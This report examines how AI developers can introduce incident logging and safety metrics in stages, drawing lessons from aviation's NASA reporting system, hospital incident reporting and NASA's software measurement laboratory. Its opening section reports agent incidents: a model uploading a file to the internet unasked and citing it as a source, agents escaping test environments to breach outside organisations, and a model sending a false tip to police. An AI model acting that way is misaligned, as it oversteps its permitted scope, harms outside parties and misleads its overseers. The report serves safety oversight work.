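# Introducing incident logging and safety metrics in stages at AI developers

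## What is logged, what is measured, and why programmes start small

Incident logging means recording, in one place and in a common form, each time a system or a safety procedure failed or nearly failed, so that the people responsible can look for causes and check whether things are improving. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done this for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, adopted it late. AI agents are models that work through multi-step tasks by themselves, running commands, browsing the web and writing files. Much of the pressure on developers to log incidents comes from these agents, because they can do a lot of damage within hours when nobody is watching.

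Few companies start an incident log from nothing. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. He observes that many firms already collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. A logging programme adds a shared rule for what counts as an incident and makes someone responsible for reading the entries.

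### Logs, reports and metrics

At an AI company, "log" can mean a raw log or an incident log. A raw log automatically records everything that happened, including each command, each network connection and the transcript. The transcript contains the instructions an agent received in one session and what it wrote and did. An incident log is a list that people keep of incident reports, which are written accounts of single events with their severity, cause and follow-up. A safety metric is a number the company tracks over time to judge how safely it works, such as confirmed incidents per million agent sessions.

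Someone has to judge which logged events should be reported as incidents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for software developers, warns that a flag from the company's automated checks means only that an agent's actions need review. The checks miss some problems and flag some legitimate work. A company that counted flags as incidents would mostly be measuring how sensitive its checks are.

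In this report, an incident is an event in which a system or procedure failed in a way that caused harm or crossed a limit set in advance. For example, a shop's chatbot might show one customer another customer's home address. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent issues a command to delete a live database and a permission check blocks it.

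A control incident is a narrower category, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, when OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service, though nobody had told it to put anything on the internet, and later tried to cite that file as its source. The condition about instruction matters because US guidance of October 2026, as the National Law Review summarises it, excludes actions that an attacker induced through a planted prompt.

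A severity level grades how bad the outcome was or could have been, and determines who investigates and how fast. The event would rank near the bottom of most scales if the file the model uploaded held a few invented figures, and at the top if it held a customer's medical records.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, while the US guidance keeps the two apart. This choice can affect the size of a log considerably. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. At those proportions, a log of 1,000 entries would shrink to fewer than 200 if it included only incidents that caused harm.

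### Where events arise and how they reach the record

Events arise at four stages of a model's development and use. In training, the developer gives the model many practice tasks and adjusts it based on the results, and an agent may find an unintended way to score well. In evaluation, staff or contractors test the model in an environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside world, sometimes on tasks that involve breaking into computers. In internal use, the company's engineers give the agent real work on the company's code. In public deployment, customers use the agent for their own work.

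*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 publicly documented cases from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the scope its operator had approved. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a production database, occurred in deployment. Bouke could count only cases that somebody had noticed and published, and a developer can probably read its own test transcripts far more freely than its customers', so the low deployment count is weak evidence that agents behave better with customers.

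Staff reports are the oldest source of logged incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which the company's models behave in unintended ways. Employees can flag a possible case and the safety and alignment teams investigate it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Staff reports cover only incidents that someone notices and is willing to write down.

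The second route is monitors, which are automated systems, often other AI models, that read transcripts and flag those a person should review. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic frontier developer, based on public documents. At this developer, automated flagging is followed by further filters and summaries, and then human auditors examine only a minority of cases in depth.

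Companies can also search transcripts that they stored earlier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The incidents were in the raw logs but had not been entered in the incident log. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that until then neither Anthropic nor the contractor that ran the tests had known that the test machines were connected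 to the live internet.

A wider search can change the answer again. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Searches can also cover public use. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that reread past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and treat a worsening in the user's mood as a hint that the model may have done something wrong. But a search finds only what the company kept and the searcher thought to look for. When every internal route fails, outsiders may report the incident. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public.

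### What a rising count means

The number of reports in a log is the product of three quantities:

reported count = real events × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of real events that staff or monitors detect. The reporting rate is the share of detected events that somebody enters in the log. The identity assumes one report per real event, so staff have to remove duplicates and false alarms first. Suppose a company has 200 events in a year. Its monitors and staff detect 40% of them and log half of those, so the log captures 20% of all events. Over the next year the company fixes many of the causes, installs better monitors and persuades people that reporting is safe.

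| | Real events | Detection rate | Reporting rate | Share recorded | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| A year later | 120 | 75% | 80% | 60% | 72 |

Reports have risen by 80% while events have fallen by 40%. A director who sees only the last column will think the company has become nearly twice as dangerous and may cut the programme that made it safer.

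Reports can also fall while events rise, which is a worse error. If events had risen from 200 to 300 while fear of blame pushed the recorded share down to 10%, the log would hold 30 reports, a quarter fewer than before, and people would probably mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

The count alone cannot separate these cases, because it depends on three unknowns. The company has to estimate the detection and reporting rates independently of the count. To estimate detection, it can stage harmless test events and see how many its monitors catch, or have people read a random sample of transcripts in full. Reporting rates are harder to estimate, but it can be done. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems.

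### Denominators, harm and precaution

Even a complete count of incidents is a poor measure of risk unless it is divided by the amount of activity that could have produced them. Ten incidents in a month is a much higher rate at a company that ran a thousand agent sessions than at one that ran ten million. Anthropic's July review is unusual in providing both numbers, six runs in 141,006, which is about 43 per million. OpenAI published six case reports with its September framework, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, and CNA reports that the company cautioned against treating them as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, puts the cases disclosed by four large developers between July and October 2026 at roughly 30 and the likely true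 number at over 80. It doesn't give the number of sessions for either figure, so these can't be converted into rates.

The choice of denominator can make a failure rate look better without any change in how models behave. Dividing the same six runs by 481 million transcripts gives a rate about 3,400 times lower. The narrower figure is better because it covers only runs in which this kind of failure was possible. Rates are also hard to compare when evaluations use different units. Across 102 published agent-safety evaluations, Bouke found 17 different units of attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, and a "session" could mean five minutes of work or two days.

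A good denominator can also show where problems are concentrated. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, agents had improvised a message board to share findings. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Bouke divides each share by the number of tasks behind it, (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700), and finds that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The ratio is per task, not per attempt, but it gives engineers a reason to start with the never-solved tasks.

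All of these figures measure harm already done or limits already crossed. Other metrics measure precautions, such as the share of agent sessions that a monitor covers or the share of test environments checked for an open internet connection before a run. One reason to track both is that grave events are rare, so their count can stay at zero for a long time by luck. Zero incidents in 10,000 independent sessions is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 300 per million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues similarly that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and not because the planes did not crash in tests.

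Precaution metrics can end up tracking whether a precaution is documented rather than whether it works. In Anthropic's evaluations, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online. A metric counting environments with such a statement would have stood at 100%. Counting the environments in which a test connection failed would have exposed the fault.

### The case for stages, and the case against

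A staged rollout introduces the programme in one part of the organisation, such as the team that runs evaluations, and extends it when stated conditions are met. One reason to start small is that real events expose flaws in definitions. OpenAI officials knew in the spring of 2026 that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but did not disclose it. CNA reports that the company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for events that fall short of a breach. Government drafters have had similar trouble. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* presented two working categories for NIST, the US standards agency: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. An agent that leaves its test environment and harms nobody fits neither category well, though the October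 guidance later supplied a definition for such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop where Raunak and Cihon spoke discussed the need for consistent terms to classify incidents. A bad definition also does more damage once it is widely used. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key.

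Programmes also start small because reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a week and a monitor flags one in a thousand. At twenty minutes each, reviewing the thousand flags would occupy more than eight people full time. Wei and Heim warn that thresholds set too low swamp a reporting system with entries of doubtful use. Starting small lets a company find out how many flags its staff can review before it switches on the rest of its monitoring.

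Trust may take the longest to build. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason individuals do not report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. Companies have fears too, because, as McGregor points out, a frank written account of harm is what an opposing lawyer would hope to obtain in a lawsuit. Staff are more likely to report their mistakes after seeing another team do so without reprisal, and a company-wide order does not give them that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly recommends precise definitions, careful building of capacity, and deadlines long enough for thorough analysis. The forum is the large developers' own industry body, so its members have an interest in avoiding short deadlines.

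One argument against introducing logging in stages is that serious failures also happen outside the pilot team. In one of Bouke's cases, an OpenAI agent intruded on an Australian statistics portal on 18 June 2026; the company detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. The TechRadar piece cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went unnoticed for 72 days. A company that waits until next year to extend its programme to other departments accepts more delays like these in the meantime. The law also makes no exception for pilots. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. California's SB 53, one of the laws on which Carlucci and colleagues based their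 generic developer, allows 15 days, or 24 hours when the danger is imminent.

These objections are reasons not to stage everything. A company could still require every department to report serious events from the first day, and introduce near misses, minor events and metrics in stages. This compromise depends on judging severity, which is often unclear at the start (an uploaded file can look trivial until someone opens it), and a new programme has had little practice at it. For mandatory reports of grave incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the organisation send a short notice soon after discovery and amend it as the investigation goes on. The same approach would work inside a company, where staff could raise the alarm before they fully understood an event.

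## Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals since 1976

Staff who report problems early are often reporting their own mistakes. US aviation has fifty years' experience of what makes people willing to do that. Hospitals adopted confidential reporting later, and research on them gives the clearest measurements of how many incidents can go unlogged.

### Why pilots distrusted the regulator's scheme

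On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

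The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, opened a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme, run from 1968 to 1971, that promised immunity to people who reported near misses between aircraft. The FAA withdrew the promise after about a year, reports fell so far that they were useless, and the agency abandoned the scheme. People who took part in an FAA study of near collisions in the same period also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied.

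The FAA therefore asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA already had researchers studying human error in aviation, and it had no power to fine anyone or suspend a licence. The FAA would pay for the system and waive most penalties, and NASA would receive the reports and keep the names. Organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners would recommend the scheme to their members only after securing agreement that the database would not identify individual airlines or the make and model of an aircraft. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the system's success to an industry committee that helped design it from the beginning.

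The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975, so much of the increase probably came from sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA. But pilots' and controllers' organisations began recommending the scheme at the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects.

### What happens to a report

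Anyone involved in flying, from a captain to a mechanic, can fill in the form online or on paper. The reporter's name and address go on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA makes an exception to confidentiality and sends it, with the name still attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

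The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and may phone the reporter with questions. Eisenbraun notes that in 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and NASA reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the strip as a receipt and destroys the original report. The reports that analysts select for full processing go into a public database under standard codes. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify these reports, so the database contains people's accounts of events rather than findings.

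When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. In one early case, a pilot was flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night when controllers cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. He asked for the safe altitude at least three times before anyone gave it to him. NASA told the FAA about his report, the second of its kind, and the FAA changed the procedure. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymous extracts so that pilots can see what became of their reports.

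In the system's first quarter, Billings, the NASA scientist who managed it, counted 1,464 reports and 130 alerts. The FAA and others answered 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70. NASA had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or about one for every 278 reports, but it cannot order anyone to act on them.

### Then and now

The designers of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. The number of reports had reached 2,568 a month by March 1996, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the system now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

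These figures depend on the amount of air traffic as well as people's willingness to report. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the early reports, but their share had fallen to 3% by February 2026, probably in part because they now have other channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for people working in aviation.

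*Incident reporting and patient safety*, a 2007 medical editorial, reports Billings's view that counting incidents is largely a waste of time. Particular changes, such as the one at Las Vegas, are better evidence of the system's value. In 1979, however, groups with a stake in the answer disagreed about whether the system had been useful. The FAA's regional directors claimed unanimously that it had taught them nothing significant they did not already know, while pilots and controllers listed specific benefits.

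### Limited immunity and its exceptions

A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake has a personal reason to send a report. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
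- the pilot can prove that he or she sent a report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

A pilot who drifts above the assigned altitude and reports it that evening would normally keep the licence, but one who ignored the altitude to save time would not get this protection. A separate regulation prevents the FAA from using the report itself in a disciplinary case, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

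The waiver was broader until 1979. One prompt report protected everyone involved in an event, and the FAA dropped its investigation as soon as it learned that a report existed. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and that the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. He complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

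Defenders of the waiver replied that only about 3% of reports involved enforcement. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, traced 28% of the blocked cases to the agency's failure to check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The two sides compromised. Reports stayed confidential, but the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation. The FAA would also finish its investigations, so that inspectors' work was no longer wasted.

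Eisenbraun feared that fewer people would report under the narrower terms. Intake in March 1996 was more than five times the monthly rate of the late 1970s, so the narrower waiver at least did not stop people from reporting, though more flying would also have raised the number of reports. NASA also kept reporters' names confidential. AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006) reports officials' statement that nobody had breached a reporter's identity in thirty years.

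### Introducing a safety management system in phases

NASA can warn an airline about a hazard, but the airline has to deal with it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, therefore expects operators to have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking that the remedies work. The 2013 edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859) suggests introducing the system in four phases over about five years.

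| Phase | Suggested time | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Name an accountable executive and a project team; compare existing processes with the requirements; write a plan; begin training |
| 2 | 12 months | Write the safety policy; give departments their responsibilities; form a safety committee; plan for emergencies |
| 3 | 18 months | Open voluntary hazard reporting; set up risk assessment and investigation; collect data and choose indicators for high-consequence events; start audits |
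| 4 | 18 months | Revise the disciplinary procedure to separate honest mistakes from deliberate violations; extend data and indicators to lower-consequence events; share safety information |

The manual justifies the phases on the grounds that the steps need to be manageable and that usable data is lacking at the start. It also allows a company to change the sequence if the comparison in the first phase shows that some parts already exist. The order is practical because it puts someone in charge of answering reports before anyone invites them. It also puts serious events before minor ones, which makes sense because serious events are few and an airline usually investigates them already, while minor events are numerous enough to require analysts and a working database.

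The manual seems to revise the disciplinary procedure too late. The safety policy in phase 2 should already state when discipline will not apply, but the manual does not bring the procedure into line with it until phase 4, after voluntary reporting has opened. The FAA's near-miss scheme collapsed over this kind of doubt about protection. A company that follows the manual would do better to settle when reporters are protected from discipline before it asks for the first report.

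The FAA has staggered its deadlines for safety management systems by type of company. A 2015 rule gave airlines until March 2018 to have a system in place. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to some manufacturers and to charter and air-tour operators, giving the operators until May 2027. Starting with airlines covers most passengers first and gives small firms time to prepare, but people on charter flights wait longest for the protection.

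### How much hospital reporting misses

Hospitals followed aviation's example in adopting incident reporting. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which made medical error a public issue in the United States, devoted a chapter to reporting systems. In England, the National Audit Office (2005) found that health service organisations had recorded about 974,000 incidents and near misses in 2004–05, but had recorded far fewer near misses than research suggested they should have.

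*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared a large English hospital's incident reports with the case notes for a sample of 1,006 admissions between January and May 2004. Five nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors read the 448 records that had at least one. The two sources together contained 324 incidents, including near misses, of which 303 were in the case notes and 54 (17%) were in the reporting system. Patients were harmed in 110 admissions, six of which were recorded in the reporting system.

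The 17% figure slightly understates how well staff reported, because the total includes incidents that not every hospital expects them to report, such as 85 unplanned readmissions, none of which the system had recorded. Staff had reported 39% of the 139 incidents of kinds that they should always have reported. They had reported 56% of falls but only 29% of drug problems. However, Sari and colleagues note that this hospital sent more reports than most to the national database, so others may have missed more.

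The overlap between the two sources also gives an estimate of how many incidents appeared in neither. Staff had reported 54 of the incidents they should always report, and 33 of those (61%) also appeared in the case notes. If the notes contained 61% of all such incidents, the 118 that reviewers found there imply a true total of about 193 (118 ÷ 0.61), of which staff reported 28%. Sari and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it assumes that a reported event is no more likely than any other to appear in the notes. A nurse who fills in a form probably also writes the event up in the notes, in which case the true total is higher. An AI developer could make the same calculation with its staff reports and its monitors' flags.

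*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of finding harmful events, using 795 patient records from three US hospitals. With the Global Trigger Tool, two or three employees search each chart for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and read further when they find one. The other two methods were automatically computed safety indicators and the hospitals' voluntary reports. According to amednews (2011), the trigger tool found 354 harmful events, the automatic indicators 35 and voluntary reports 4. None of those four reports concerned a death or an event that required a life-saving intervention, although the trigger tool found 18 such events. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* puts the total from all three methods at 393,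 so voluntary reports caught about 1%.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) estimated a higher but still low share of harmful events reported, 14%, in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. According to Levy's *Tracking Adverse Events* (2012), all 189 hospitals in the sample had a reporting system, and their administrators relied on it heavily. Staff had reported 40 of the harmful events; the hospitals investigated 28 of these and changed a policy after 5. If the 40 were 14% of all harmful events, there were about 285, and fewer than 2% led to a policy change.

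According to the inspector general, staff left some events unreported partly because they did not recognise them as harm. Sari and colleagues list other reasons from earlier research, including lack of time, lack of feedback and fear of blame. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) lists much the same reasons, including fear of blame, even though most of the maternity units it covers now report electronically.

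### Collecting too much and learning too little

A hospital that rarely changed anything after receiving incident reports would not have benefited from more of them. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015, in print 2016), Macrae writes that "we collect too much and do too little" and blames the way health care copied aviation. Airlines had investigated accidents for decades before they began to collect reports in bulk, but hospitals built the databases without the investigators.

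Macrae gives the example of patient falls. They made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English national system, or some 340,000 reports, most of which contained little new. A ward that reports the same kind of fall every week is reporting diligently but learning little from it. Macrae would count common events in some other way and keep incident reporting for serious, unusual or surprising events. A report then needs only enough detail to show that something deserves investigation, and the investigators find out the rest. He would also judge managers by what they improved after an investigation. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) point out in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that government regulators were using the reports at the time to assess how safe each hospital was. Macrae warns that such use tempts hospitals to manipulate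 the reports.

Macrae argues from experience and cites no trial in which hospitals that reported less and investigated more had fewer injuries. Aviation also fits his argument less well than he suggests. NASA accepts reports of anything the reporter considers unsafe and receives far more than it can analyse in full, so it sorts them quickly. Collecting many reports does little harm if someone reads every one and can set most of them aside. His case is strongest against hospitals that used the total number of reports as a measure of safety and had nobody free to investigate.

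The English health service has since moved closer to Macrae's position. He had advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended a national investigator, and the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began work in April 2017. In October 2023 it became an independent statutory body, with legal protection for what witnesses tell it. In 2022 NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which lets hospitals choose to investigate the events they can learn most from. The previous rules had required a full investigation of every serious incident. A new national reporting system replaced the old one in 2024. The investigator may not remain independent, however. In July 2025 Penny Dash's review for the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. The same organization would then handle both investigation and enforcement,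 as the FAA did in 1975.

### What a company that investigates itself can copy

An AI developer can follow most of NASA's procedure without an outside body. It can use a short form, have two people read each report within days, call the reporter with questions and send back an account of what changed. It can also adopt its own written policy of limited immunity. For example, an engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet by mistake would face no penalty if they reported it within ten days, but one who switched off a monitor to meet a deadline would not be protected. Macrae adds that in aviation an independent safety team usually runs the reporting system and answers to the board, so that line managers cannot filter bad news or use reports to punish people.

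Confidentiality is harder for AI developers to copy. NASA can destroy the link between a person and an event because it holds the only copy of the name. An AI developer's raw logs show who launched each session, and in a team of eight, colleagues can guess who was involved. Because the company cannot promise anonymity, it has to promise how it will use the information. Staff will believe that promise only if the company keeps it the first time doing so is inconvenient. The promise also does not bind regulators or courts, which can still act on what the log contains, so some people have proposed a legal safe harbour for developers that report promptly.

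NASA's lack of a stake in the findings is even harder to reproduce. In 1979 it published a study of near collisions that contradicted the FAA's projections, and the FAA could not stop the publication. A safety team inside an AI company might have to publish a finding that delays its employer's next model. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability well, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that AI incidents be reported to an independent outside body and that a separate agency investigate the significant ones. Nuclear operators take another approach by reviewing one another.

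Aviation Safety Action Programs at airlines are a compromise that is closer to an AI developer's position. Employees report to their own company, and a committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the union decides what to do about each case. The company still runs the investigation, but it cannot close a case by itself.

Programmes inside organisations still have to keep people reporting, and recent figures are hard to interpret. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) projected 543 reports from the US Air Force's transport fleet in the 2025 fiscal year, down 21% from 688, and treated the fall as a concern. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded a drop in members' reports from 210 in January to 146 in June. Rule violations fell from six to none over the same months, which could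 mean safer flying, but the foundation acknowledged that people might be reporting less.

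## Software measurement programmes from the 1970s to the early 2000s

In the 1970s, some software managers began asking engineers to record every defect and the hours spent on each part of the work, all while finishing the product. This was much more than the reports pilots and nurses file when something goes wrong. These measurement programmes are the closest precedent for safety metrics at an AI developer, because in both cases the people who supply the data have a release date to meet and may never see how it is used.

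*History of software metrics*, a page on Queen Mary University of London's website, calls Grady and Caswell's 1987 book about Hewlett-Packard the first and most extensive account of a company-wide measurement programme. NASA had started a programme in a single division a decade earlier, and the people who ran it later wrote a candid account of how it ended.

### NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory

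The laboratory began in August 1976 with a one-year grant of $50,000 from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to the University of Maryland. It studied the programmers who wrote Goddard's flight dynamics software, which supports spacecraft from the ground. Most of that software came from a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). Basili, McGarry and colleagues recall in *Lessons learned from 25 years of process improvement* (2002) that ten people, none of them full time, set out to follow 12 projects with seven forms. The forms recorded the software's features, changes and errors, and the effort and computer time spent on it.

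By 1978 the project had about 2,000 forms, more than part-time academics could handle. The laboratory shortened the forms and brought in professional staff. From then on, programmers and managers filled in the forms, CSC checked them, Goddard encoded them and ran them through a validation program, and the university checked them again before entering them in the database. Workshops taught people to fill in the forms consistently. After a few years most of the staff had never worked without the forms and treated them as a normal part of the job.

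Many of the programmers were reluctant at first because they feared that managers would use the data to evaluate them, and the researchers had to keep assuring them that this would not happen. CSC feared the cost, so NASA offered to pay and set aside 10% of each project's budget. Filling in and processing the forms took about 5% of development costs at first and 1% to 2% later. With analysis and reporting, the total was about 10%. Between 1975 and 1990 the laboratory spent $6 million on collecting, checking and storing data and $8 million on research and on putting the results into practice. The software itself cost $130 million. An AI developer that pays for monitors and a database but not for analysts would be leaving out more than half of what NASA paid for.

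The laboratory reported that the projects' defect rates fell by 75% and their costs by 55% in 1987–1991, and by 37% and 42% in 1991–1995. It deserves some of the credit, because it recommended a new practice only after trying it on one or more pilot projects. But over roughly the same period, the share of code reused from earlier systems rose from 20% to more than 80%, and reusing working code reduces both costs and defects. The laboratory had studied and encouraged this reuse. Nobody ran similar projects without the laboratory for comparison, and its account comes from people who had worked there, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from measurement.

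Staff also stopped filling in forms during a crisis, so projects that were going badly accounted for a disproportionate share of the missing data. This gap matters more for safety than for cost estimates. If people neglected an incident log under the same pressure, it would be emptiest in the weeks before a release.

### Why the laboratory closed

For almost 20 years the head of Goddard's Flight Dynamics Division ran both software development and the laboratory, so he could insist that developers fill in the data collection forms. This arrangement was unusual. In a study of 20 American and Japanese companies in the early 1980s, staff mostly ignored a chief engineer who told them to collect data but did not manage their projects.

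In 1994 the laboratory won the IEEE Computer Society's first award for improving software processes. Around the same time the division chief retired, forecasts pointed to a budget cut of 25% to 30%, and NASA adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". A reorganisation in 1997 dissolved the division and let each project manager choose how to work. Many of the managers had never worked with the laboratory and saw it as an overhead. Qualified scientists turned down jobs there because the posts offered no career path. The laboratory faded away towards the end of 2001.

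Basili and colleagues also blame themselves. Feedback to projects was often late, the laboratory was slow to make contacts outside flight dynamics, and it explained its value poorly. They say a programme needs the support of at least a quarter of first-level managers to survive, but give no data for this figure. The laboratory's successes did not protect it either. Basili and colleagues think that by making flight dynamics software simpler to build, the laboratory helped to make a separate division unnecessary.

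The lesson about authority applies to routine data such as hours and defect counts, where the main risk is that nobody bothers to supply them. In aviation, reporting one's own mistake can end a career, so the team that runs the reporting system is usually independent of line managers. An AI developer needs both kinds of information. The head of engineering could require every team to supply session counts and monitoring data, while a separate safety team receives the staff reports.

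### The Goal Question Metric method

By the early 1980s the laboratory was, in its founders' words, "drowning in data". Its remedy was the Goal Question Metric method (GQM), which starts from what the organisation wants to know and collects only the data needed to find out. Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, in *The Goal Question Metric Approach* (1994), set it out roughly as follows:

1. State a goal in four parts: a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. Their example is to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of processing change requests (object) from the project manager's viewpoint.
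2. Write questions whose answers would show whether the goal is being met. How fast is processing now? Do people actually follow the documented process? Is performance improving?
3. Choose metrics that answer each question, such as the average processing time, the percentage of cases over a limit, or the current average divided by a baseline average and multiplied by 100.
4. Decide how to collect and check the data, and interpret the results according to rules set beforehand.

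The viewpoint matters because a customer may care about a process's slowest request while a manager cares about the average. The method also allows subjective metrics, such as a manager's rating of the process, and recommends them where a process is still too informal or unstable to measure exactly.

Suppose an AI developer wants its agents to stay within their permitted scope. Its GQM goal might be to reduce (purpose) the frequency of out-of-scope actions (issue) by the agents its engineers use (object), from the viewpoint of the head of safety. Three questions would cover most of this goal.

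| Question | Metrics | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| How often do agents act outside their permissions? | Confirmed breaches per million sessions | Incident log; session counts |
| How many breaches does the company miss? | Share of staged breaches that monitors catch; share of sessions monitored | Regular tests; monitoring records |
| Do the written limits hold in practice? | Share of sampled limits that block a harmless attempt to exceed them | Engineers' test attempts |

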